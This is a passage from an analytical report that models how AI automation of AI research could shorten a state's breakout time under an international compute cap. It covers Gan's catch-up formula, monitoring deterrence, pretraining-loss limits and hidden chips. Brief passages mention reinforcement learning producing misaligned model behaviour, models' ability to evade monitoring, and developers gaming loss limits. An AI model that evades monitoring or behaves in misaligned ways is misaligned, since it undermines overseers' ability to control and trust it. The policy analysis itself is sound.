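At tenfold growth, a response of 9% would be enough for the loop to sustain itself. At the rate for small training runs, which may be closer to a capped state's position, the loop is far from doing so. Research effort has probably also grown faster since AI began doing more of the work, which would lower the return to research and raise every threshold in the table.

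Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, so the condition could hold soon. Anthropic's later figures don't clearly show a rise. The uplift its staff reported tripled between April and October 2026. At the recent pace, Anthropic's own index would have gained about 14 points in that time, so uplift again rose by roughly 8% per point. This is a crude check, since the polls were informal and Anthropic's index may not use quite the same scale as the ECI.

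### Narrow and broad capabilities

A self-sustaining acceleration might not give a state the capabilities it wants from a breakout. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. A state's models could therefore improve faster and faster at making training more efficient, but only slowly at planning a military campaign or running a factory.

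The gap could arise because models learn fastest where they can check their own work, as they can in much of AI research. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Broad capabilities will accelerate as well only if better algorithms keep improving them, and those improvements could shrink as other kinds of data run short.

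Even within AI research, AI may help with only some of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55%, a gain of 1.8 times. Another tenfold improvement brings the gain to 1.98 times, and no further improvement to that process can bring it to 2. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It would look like the start of an intelligence explosion until the other process became the bottleneck.

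Work that only people can do creates a similar limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which efficiency gains let the same chips supply more AI research labour, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. A capped state benefits from both, but adding more copies of an AI helps less and less if a few essential tasks still need a person. The model leaves out limits on experimental and training compute, so it can't show whether a capped state would have an intelligence explosion.

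An assessor can use a high research speed multiplier on well-specified tasks to predict a decisive gain only if the gain depends on such tasks. A gain in offensive hacking probably does, since a program can check whether an attack worked. Broad military or economic superiority would require much more than well-specified tasks.

### How labour might overcome the bottleneck

Chan and colleagues make the best case for an intelligence explosion without extra chips. Their calculation of a tenfold speed-up starts from full automation. The number of automated researchers then grows in proportion to software quality, so progress accelerates if the return to research effort, r = λ/β, is greater than 1.

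Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues use the averages of the underlying values, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

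The estimates of r are uncertain, with 90% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2 for the three fields. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising unless something else was also growing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r would be lower if compute were fixed.

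Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion depend on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed β. If the estimate of 1.40 reflects labour and compute growing together, that weight would have to be at least 72%. Even the two-thirds that Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI is slightly too low. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion happens only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

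Besides better extrapolation, Chan and colleagues list other possible ways around the bottleneck: more compute-efficient experiments, research directions that need less compute, and algorithmic advances that need no experiments. Very capable AI might also contribute something that no number of mediocre researchers could. Existing estimates of r mostly ignore improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise r. These improvements also avoid the wait for a new training run, which can take three months or more.

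*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an earlier paper Davidson co-wrote, gives such an explosion, if it happens, about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year through software alone, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. These estimates are judgements built on a model.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is the first substantial evidence from a real developer. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages and asks how much the finding should change anyone's mind about each:

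1. Higher capability leads to more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before, since a moderate rise in the ECI produced a large increase in labour.
2. More labour leads to more research effort. Labour growth sped up at Anthropic while compute growth did not, and progress still roughly doubled in speed. This rules out views on which compute is already a strict bottleneck, but not a bottleneck that appears later.
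3. More research effort leads to higher capability. Davidson thinks this is a little stronger than he had thought, because some of the speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning.

The second stage matters most under a compute cap, and the production function shows why a doubling of research speed is weak evidence of how much faster research could get. Suppose AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.8 times as fast, as METR's central estimates imply. If the staff's reported uplift of 12 is right, equal weights and a σ of 0.5 fit this almost exactly, and the speed-up is already close to its ceiling of 2. If the true uplift is only about 3.2, a σ of 1 fits just as well, and there is no ceiling. An assessor could distinguish the two cases as labour uplift keeps rising, because progress would hardly get any faster in the first.

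Davidson also says progress may depend on scale, although METR foresaw no bottleneck that would soon slow Anthropic down. Overall, he thinks the evidence favours acceleration but is not overwhelming. Even if progress never becomes self-accelerating, he expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast.

None of these figures carries over directly to a state with capped compute, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout. Anthropic's safety policy also assumes such growth. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration is twice the earlier pace, provided the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. A doubling can therefore meet the threshold while compute grows at its usual rate.

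An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a company without help from AI gets half its progress from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. If AI then triples the speed of algorithmic progress, the company's total rate doubles, from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. A state with capped compute and equally good AI loses the contribution from larger runs, which leaves 1.5. If a fixed number of chips for experiments also halves its algorithmic progress, its rate is 0.75, lower than the company's rate without AI.

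## Calculating breakout time for a state

To calculate a breakout time from a research speed multiplier, an assessor also needs to know how far the state has to go and how much of that distance it can cover by copying. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines all three in one formula. In the main case of Gan's model, the breakout ends when a follower catches up with a leader that has halted.

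### How a follower catches a halted leader

The follower gains capability in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap in capability, G, remains:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Copying therefore fades as the gap narrows. Adding up the time it takes to close the whole gap gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the gap when the leader halts, and δG/a is the ratio of copying to own research at that moment.

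Nobody can observe a or δ directly, so Gan infers them from two judgements in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026. The first is that American models lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. The second is that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on American models' outputs. Gan uses a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time.

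A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would close a six-month lag in six months. If it needs 12 months, much of its earlier progress must have come from copying. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up imply that δG/a is about 3.9 and δ is about 0.132, so the follower closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month by copying. The table, calculated from Gan's formula, shows how the catch-up proceeds.

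| Months since the leader halted | Gap remaining | Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 70% |
| 6 | 31% | 55% |
| 9 | 13% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |

The follower closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight for the second half. Without copying, it would need almost two and a half years to close the whole gap.

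### Why the window shrinks during a pause

In a fuller version of Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so each country's potential research speed doubles every year. While both comply, neither uses this potential, and the gap in capability stays the same. But a follower that breaks out a year into the pause starts with twice the research speed it would have had on the first day.

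A follower that breaks out at the start of the pause takes 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of compliance it would take 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitoring that was fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow. A leader that takes ten months to discover a breakout still has two months left if the breakout began on the first day of the pause. If it began a year into the pause, the follower caught up more than a month before the discovery.

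If a compute cap held, breakout time would not shrink for this reason. The follower would have the same chips in the second year as in the first, so a later breakout would be no faster. Plan A lets hardware grow, so the AI Futures Project included what it calls mutually assured compute destruction to limit the danger from the extra chips.

The window could shrink even under a perfect cap on chips. The AI Futures Project points out that even if companies had to spend all their compute on serving customers, their staff could keep finding ways to run models with less compute. Companies might also generate training data and save it for later. Either would give a later breakout a better start on the same chips.

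### Breakout times at different research speeds

The next table shows breakout times calculated from Gan's formula by multiplying the follower's research speed, a, by different amounts while holding compute, the initial gap and δ fixed. The results are not Gan's own. Each multiplier is the increase in research speed that remains after accounting for all the limits from fixed compute, not the labour uplift.

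Between equal states, a breakout ends when one has built a decisive lead. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of work at the reference speed, and the state has no one ahead of it to copy, its breakout time is 12 months divided by the multiplier.

| Research speed multiplier | Follower six months behind | Equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.3 | 10.5 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 8.2 months | 6 months |
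| 3 | 6.3 months | 4 months |

Doubling research speed halves the breakout time between equals, because a state with nobody to copy makes all its progress through its own research. It cuts the follower's breakout time by only about a third. At the start, copying accounts for four-fifths of the follower's progress, so doubling the speed of its own research makes it only 20% faster overall. The speedup grows as the gap closes and approaches a full doubling near the end.

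How much the follower gains from faster research depends on how much of its progress comes from copying, which is uncertain. If the lag is four months and the catch-up time is still 12 months, copying supplies 94% of the follower's initial progress, and doubling its research speed gives a breakout time of 9.3 months. If the lag is eight months, copying supplies 58%, and the same doubling gives a breakout time of 7.3 months.

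In Gan's fuller version, potential research speed doubles in a year, so doubling the follower's research speed at the start has exactly the same effect as letting a year of the pause go by. The follower's breakout time is therefore 8.6 months, close to the simple formula's 8.2.

Measuring a follower's own research can also show how much of its speed comes from copying the leader. An assessor who only sees the follower staying six months behind knows its total speed but not how much of it is copying. Gan compares followers with the same lag and initial speed, which would look alike on a capability index until the leader stopped. A follower whose own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. One whose research runs at 27%, with correspondingly less copying, needs 9.1 months, and one that copies nothing needs six.

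### How much monitoring deters a breakout

A shorter window requires better monitoring. Gan calculates how much better by treating the agreement as a game in which each state compares what it would get from complying and from cheating. On Gan's scale, each state gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other side doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if they race openly, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. The calculation then has four steps:

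1. A state that breaks out gets 3.2 if it succeeds. If the other side discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in a race, worth 1.0.
2. Complying is at least as good as this gamble if the chance of discovery is 32% or more, since 68% of 3.2 plus 32% of 1.0 is about 2.5.
3. Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of none during a window of w months is e^(−mw). Getting that chance down to 68% takes a rate of m = 0.383/w.
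4. Monitoring costs each state 27 × m. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither state will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 a month.

The two limits meet at a window of 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth to either state. In Gan's fuller version, the agreement stops being workable after 18.9 months of the pause, when the follower's window falls below this level.

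The next table applies the same test to the breakout times above. Like Gan's main example, it assumes that the other side can restart immediately.

| Research speed multiplier | Follower: discoveries needed a month | Result | Equal states: discoveries needed a month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | Passes | 0.032 | Passes |
| 1.3 | 0.037 | Passes | 0.041 | Passes |
| 2 | 0.047 | Passes | 0.064 | Fails |
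| 3 | 0.061 | Fails | 0.096 | Fails |

The agreement fails once the multiplier exceeds about 2.6 for the follower or about 1.7 for equal states. If the other side needs two months to restart, the breakout has to take at least 8.89 months to leave a long enough window, and the limits fall to about 1.7 for the follower and 1.35 for equal states. The agreement then fails in both cases at a multiplier of two.

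Both states must accept the same level of monitoring, so it has to be high enough to deter the one that does research faster. Suppose two otherwise equal states have multipliers of 1.3 and 2. Deterring the slower state would take 0.041 discoveries a month, a level of monitoring both would accept. But deterring the faster state takes 0.064 a month, which neither would accept, so no agreement is possible.

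At the minimum rate of monitoring that passes the test, 68% of breakouts would still succeed. States comply only because a 32% chance of ending up in a race is enough to deter them. A government that wanted to limit a breakout's chance of success to 10% would need 0.19 discoveries a month with a 12-month window, more than three times what either state would pay for.

### How measurement error spreads

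The multipliers of 1.3, 2 and 3 are the low, central and high figures from METR's assessment of Anthropic. An assessor who knew only that a rival's multiplier was between 1.3 and 3 couldn't tell whether an agreement would work, because the breakout time could be from 6.3 to 10.5 months for a follower and from 4 to 9.2 months for equal states, and both ranges include the 6.89-month limit.

The top of METR's range for the multiplier is 2.3 times the bottom. Between equals, the longest breakout time is also 2.3 times the shortest. For the follower, it is only 1.7 times the shortest, because part of the time goes to copying, which doesn't depend on the multiplier. Errors in measuring research automation therefore change the estimate most between equals, which is also where automation predicts breakout time best.

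More precise measurement would help most near the limits. Between equals, an assessor mainly needs to know whether the multiplier is above or below 1.7. Even the narrower range from Anthropic's benchmark scores, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values on both sides of 1.7. METR also reports that much of the internal evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. An assessor studying an uncooperative rival would have far less evidence.

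The errors also have different consequences. If an assessor believes the multiplier between equals is 1.3 when it is really 2, the states will set monitoring at a rate of 0.041 discoveries a month. Over the true window of six months, that gives a 22% chance of discovery, below the 32% needed to deter a breakout. If the assessor makes the opposite mistake, the states will reject an agreement that would have worked.

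### Counting automation only once

Gan's fuller version already includes the effect of better models on research speed, which eventually reaches a tenfold increase with the same compute. When states are equally matched, the first 12 months' worth of full-speed progress roughly doubles a state's research productivity. An assessor who added a multiplier of two for these improvements would count them twice.

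The simple formula assumes research speed is constant throughout the breakout, so the assessor enters the multiplier once, based on what the state's models can do on the day the breakout begins. To include improvements made during the breakout, the assessor should use the fuller version, which calculates them. The two versions give similar results for a follower six months behind, because its research productivity rises by only about 14% while it catches up.

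Automation can also be counted twice if the baseline already includes it. The AI Futures Project made its 12-month estimate in August 2026, so the estimate already includes any help Chinese developers were getting from AI at the time. METR's figure of two, by contrast, compares Anthropic with its own earlier pace. The multiplier in the formula should be the rival's research speed divided by the speed assumed in the 12-month estimate. If AI had already made a follower 1.5 times as fast by August 2026, and tests now show that it is twice as fast as before AI, the right multiplier is 1.33, and its breakout time is 10.3 months rather than 8.2.

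### Assumptions behind the results

The 12-month figure also assumes that China keeps adding chips, because the AI Futures Project was considering a halt by the United States alone. Catching up should take longer under a cap that held. If compute stops growing in Gan's fuller version and everything else stays the same, the follower's breakout time rises to about 15 months, or about 10 with doubled research speed and 8 with tripled speed. All three pass the test, so the simple formula's failure at a multiplier of three is far from certain.

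For two equal countries, the failure at a multiplier of two also depends on whether compute is fixed. If both countries' chip stocks keep growing, Gan's equation gives a breakout time of 7.0 months instead of six, which is just long enough to pass. The time is longer because the decisive lead is then 12 months of progress with growing compute, which is more progress than 12 months with fixed compute. A state that finishes early has to make that progress before most of the new chips arrive.

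The payoffs affect the result even more than the research speeds do. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also an assumption. Halving that cost lowers the minimum window to 3.45 months, and all eight cases in the table pass. Doubling it raises the window to 13.8 months, and all eight fail, including those with no acceleration. The limits of 2.6 and 1.7 show how the parts of the calculation fit together, but a negotiator shouldn't treat them as real thresholds.

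The results also depend on how each side expects a race to turn out. In Gan's main example, each state would get half of the control over the outcome. If the leader would instead get 60%, the follower gains less from complying, and the minimum window rises to 11.2 months. A follower with a multiplier of 1.3 would then fail the test.

A higher risk of catastrophe can make an agreement harder to keep. The payoffs in the main example assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both states race, but the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model assumes 80%. At that level, a leader that discovers a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months of the pause, safety research has reduced the danger of a race enough to make the threat credible. The agreement then holds only until about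 month 10, when the shrinking window ends it.

Breakout time also depends on what one chooses to count as "decisive". If equal states needed a lead worth 18 months of work at the reference speed, the breakout times would be 18, 9 and 6 months, and the agreement would pass at a multiplier of two. If a lead worth nine months were enough, the agreement would fail at any multiplier above about 1.3. For the follower, Gan treats catching up as decisive, which makes sense only if a temporary lead has some immediate use.

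Gan also assumes that a state that responds in time returns to an even race. That is reasonable against the baseline follower, whose own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Even if the follower tripled its speed, it would reach only about 39% of the leader's pace, so a leader that restarted while still ahead would stay ahead. The assumption is less reasonable between states with equal chips but unequal automation. If the state that broke out does research twice as fast as the other, the slower state will keep falling behind after it restarts, however early it discovers the breakout.

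Finally, these breakout times apply to a cheating state that uses its full research capacity. A hidden project would probably have only some of the state's chips. Under Gan's square-root assumption, a project with a quarter of the compute does research at half the speed. If automation then doubled that speed, the breakout would again take 12 months, whether the state was a follower or an equal.

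## Comparing research automation with other predictors of breakout

A hidden project with only a quarter of a state's chips can lose as much speed from having fewer chips as it gains from automation, so an assessor who measured only automation could badly misjudge the project. To be the best predictor, research automation has to beat the alternatives on effect (how much a predictor changes breakout time), warning (how early the predictor changes), and observability (how well outsiders can measure it).

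Research automation does well on effect, since doubling research speed halves the breakout time between equals. Its performance on warning is mixed. An assessor can test a state's models before any breakout begins, but the results go out of date quickly. The AI-led share of Anthropic's research rose from 1% to 26% in five months, less time than most of the breakouts calculated above would take. Research automation does worst on observability. Anthropic acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI laboratories, and a rival state's hidden project would be even harder to observe.

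### Declared and hidden chips

Gan changed five inputs of the model one at a time: compute growth, monitoring cost, diffusion rate, discount rate and the length of the takeoff period. For each change, Gan measured the effect on the last month of a pause in which both states would still pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. Compute growth and monitoring cost moved that date most. The table also shows the effect of a slower restart.

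| Change | Last workable month |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The other side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |

This ranking is weaker evidence for chips as a predictor than it looks. Its five inputs don't include how much AI speeds up research, so it can't rank chips above automation. Monitoring cost determines how long a window the agreement needs, but doesn't affect how fast a breakout goes. An effective cap would stop compute growth, so only hidden chips could still come as a surprise.

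Declared chips score well on warning and observability. A state has to buy, house and power them, and inspectors can watch each step. Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Distributed training lets many small sites work as one, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

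Hidden chips are a much bigger problem. The Plan A team estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, a 14-fold range. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress rises with experimental compute to the power 0.45, so a 14-fold difference in chips changes research speed 3.3-fold. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, is only 2.3-fold. On these figures, uncertainty about how many chips a rival has hidden matters more than uncertainty about how far AI has accelerated its research. Inspectors would also get little warning, because the chips would be diverted before the deal, when nobody is counting them yet.

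### The visible lead and what a follower copies

The visible capability lead is the easiest predictor to observe, because anyone can run benchmarks on released models. But Gan calls it a poor measure of the time left to respond. As chips accumulate during a pause, the follower needs less time to catch up, even though the lead stays the same.

Followers that are equally far behind can also catch up at very different speeds. A follower that is six months behind but has as much research capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even if it copies nothing. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Gan attributes this follower's speed to compute, but the model would give the same 4.4 months if the extra speed came from better automated researchers.

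Estimates of the actual lead vary. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity. Both compare public models, but American laboratories have stronger ones they haven't released, so the real lead is probably longer.

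The length of the lead affects whether copying or original research is more worth measuring. In Gan's baseline, a 10% cut in diffusion and a 10% cut in the follower's own research each add about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. They tie because the lag is exactly half the catch-up time. For small cuts, the general rule is:

months added by cutting own research = size of cut × lag

months added by cutting diffusion = size of cut × (catch-up time − lag)

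If the catch-up time stays at 12 months but the lag is only three months, which is Raschka's figure, a 10% cut in diffusion adds about 0.9 months to the catch-up time and a 10% cut in the follower's own research adds 0.3, so an assessor should care more about diffusion. If the lag is seven months, the top of Epoch AI's range for cybersecurity, the same cuts add 0.5 and 0.7 months, so the follower's own research matters more. Larger cuts follow a similar pattern in the fuller model, where halving diffusion raises the baseline catch-up time to 14.9 months and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

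One way to copy is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) cites an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account gives a rate of diffusion that an assessor could use. American companies can look for distillation in their own usage records, which makes it easier to observe than research inside China.

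Published work may matter just as much. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years. Because the recipes and datasets were public, a state could have had the whole gain without doing any original research. The experiment covered only pretraining, and its budget was 1/100,000 of the draft treaty's limit.

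### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on who or what does the research. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a text, take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the negative natural logarithms:

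loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If the probability is 41%, the loss is about 0.9, which is roughly the loss of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of the company's own code.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. In the central passage, which Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

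The loss can give an assessor early warning because it is known as soon as pretraining ends, before later training has made the model useful, and Kaplan agrees that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be at that stage. But trends in loss can change abruptly. A fall from 0.9 to 0.69 would have taken almost ten years at OpenAI's pace before February 2026, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated it, but would take 16 months at the pace since then.

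Loss per token also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 9. If the first splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the second into 13, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.69, and the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. Dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens would fix this, provided everyone used the same text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset.

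Kaplan's reply for Anthropic, published in December, welcomed the data but listed three drawbacks of basing limits on loss. One is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the three drawbacks in detail. The table gives figures from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

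| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 came with no visible change in loss. Anthropic was gaining roughly 15 points a year before October 2025, and at that rate 22 points would take almost a year and a half. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

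Another drawback is that a developer could avoid a limit by changing its training to raise the loss without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to distinguish from legitimate changes in training.

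Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and some evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

A low loss is therefore good evidence that a state has a strong model to build on, but a high loss is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that under a limit on loss, developers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so anyone who broke the limit could catch up very quickly. Loss would then stay flat while breakout time shrank, which is also the problem with the visible lead.

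Kaplan would track how much AI speeds up AI research in addition to loss, capability after all training, and the ability to evade monitoring.

### What algorithmic progress does to a cap on training operations

Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains counts against using the size of training runs to predict capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some strong models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

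In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the claim covers only most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have taken more than 10^26 operations. Still, the difference between thresholds matters a great deal for hiding a training run. The table assumes that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, and costs about $31,000, the price implied by the draft treaty's figure for 16 chips.

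| Size of training run | H100s needed to finish in three months | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | about 32,000 | $1 billion |
| 10^25 operations | about 3,200 | $100 million |
| 10^24 operations | about 320 | $10 million |

If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s (a round number for illustration), the Plan A team's range for diverted compute would be 10,000 to 140,000 chips. In three months, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of about 3 × 10^25 operations, and 140,000 could complete one of about 4 × 10^26. A hidden project might or might not be able to train a model the size of Anthropic's larger ones, depending on where in that range its compute fell.

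Better algorithms and data also weaken any fixed threshold over time. The draft treaty assumes that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Patel and Han's small models imply a gain of about 1.9-fold a year, at which the same reduction would take just over seven years. Negotiators would have to lower the threshold on a schedule, but they don't know how fast.

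A rival's total number of chips remains a useful predictor of breakout, even if the size of its largest training run does not. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a limit on training runs doesn't restrict the compute used for those experiments. Tadepalli concludes from Anthropic's record that regulation should restrict research compute, which a cap on total chips would do.

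### Research talent and stored ideas

Automated researchers add to a state's human ones, so talent and automation combine into a single quantity, research labour. A state with 4,000 researchers and a labour uplift of two has as much research labour as a state with 2,000 researchers and an uplift of four. Talent is easier to observe than automation, because headcount changes slowly and outsiders can estimate it from public sources. But headcount can understate the importance of a few exceptional people. For example, two contestants together set 25 of the NanoGPT records.

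There is little state-level evidence about talent, but OpenAI's record shows how much can depend on people. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) explains the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss without appealing to automation. On gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used chips that had become available in the meantime. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the March 2026 model, codenamed Spud, in similar terms. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is right, but thinks any other has to be more convincing.

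If gw is right, the episode resembles a breakout from a cap, because OpenAI suddenly used spare chips on ideas it had stored up. A test of how much research OpenAI's models could do in February 2026 would not have revealed the ideas or the chips. New methods can also speed up progress suddenly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best capability scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. That was ten months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when there was still no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster.

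### When chips or automation predict better

The best argument for using the number of chips to predict breakout is that it matters more as AI automates more of the research, because automated researchers need chips too. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the number of chips and on how much research the AI does per chip. Doubling a state's chips then doubles both its labour and its experiments, which doubles progress in the formula Tadepalli uses, while doubling the research done per chip raises progress only about 1.5-fold. A state with twice its rival's chips would stay ahead unless the rival's AI did more than 3.5 times as much research per chip.

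The best argument for using automation as a predictor is that it can change quickly. The labour uplift that Anthropic's staff reported tripled in six months, although the figures come from informal polls and the true change may have been smaller. In the same formula, tripling labour speeds up progress as much as multiplying experimental compute by 3.8. A state could triple its labour uplift without buying anything, but it would struggle to nearly quadruple its chips in six months without anyone noticing.

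Which predictor is better also depends on the agreement. Plan A makes research transparent, so a hidden project could use everyone's algorithms, and its chips would set it apart. The draft treaty bans research, so a secret project would have less to copy. If inspectors had also accounted for nearly all the chips, the project's own ability to do research would matter most. Research automation is therefore the better predictor when chips are equal and well verified, new algorithms stay secret, and labour can replace experiments. The case for it weakens if any of these conditions fails.

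A combined measure uses both. The next table compares four hypothetical states that cannot copy anyone and need a lead worth 12 months of work at the reference speed. Labour and chips are multiples of the reference state's, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for chips. The last two columns give breakout times when labour replaces experiments fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1) and when it doesn't (σ of 0.5).

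| State | Labour | Chips | Breakout time, σ = 1 | Breakout time, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| More automation | 3 | 1 | 6.6 months | 7.6 months |
| More chips | 1 | 4 | 6.4 months | 8.0 months |
| More automation, fewer chips | 3 | 0.25 | 12.2 months | 23.8 months |

An assessor who looked only at automation would expect the second and fourth states to be equally fast, and one who counted only chips would see no difference between the first and second. The combined measure separates all the states, but only because the table assumes the formula is correct. The assessor would also need a better estimate of σ to tell whether the fourth state needs one year or two. For a follower, the assessor would still have to account for copying by entering the resulting research speed in Gan's formula.

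An estimate of breakout time that uses both measures has the errors of both. If the 3.3-fold uncertainty from hidden chips and the 2.3-fold uncertainty from automation are independent, the overall uncertainty is about 4.3-fold, so a breakout with a central estimate of six months could take anywhere from about three months to twelve. Knowing exactly how many chips a rival has hidden would cut the uncertainty to 2.3-fold, while a perfect measure of its automation would cut it only to 3.3-fold. On these numbers, an assessor should spend any extra money on looking for chips. But the 2.3-fold figure comes from a company that let evaluators in, and the range for an uncooperative state would be wider. If it were wider than 3.3-fold, better tests of automation would help more than looking for chips.

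## Measuring a rival state's models and writing the result into an agreement

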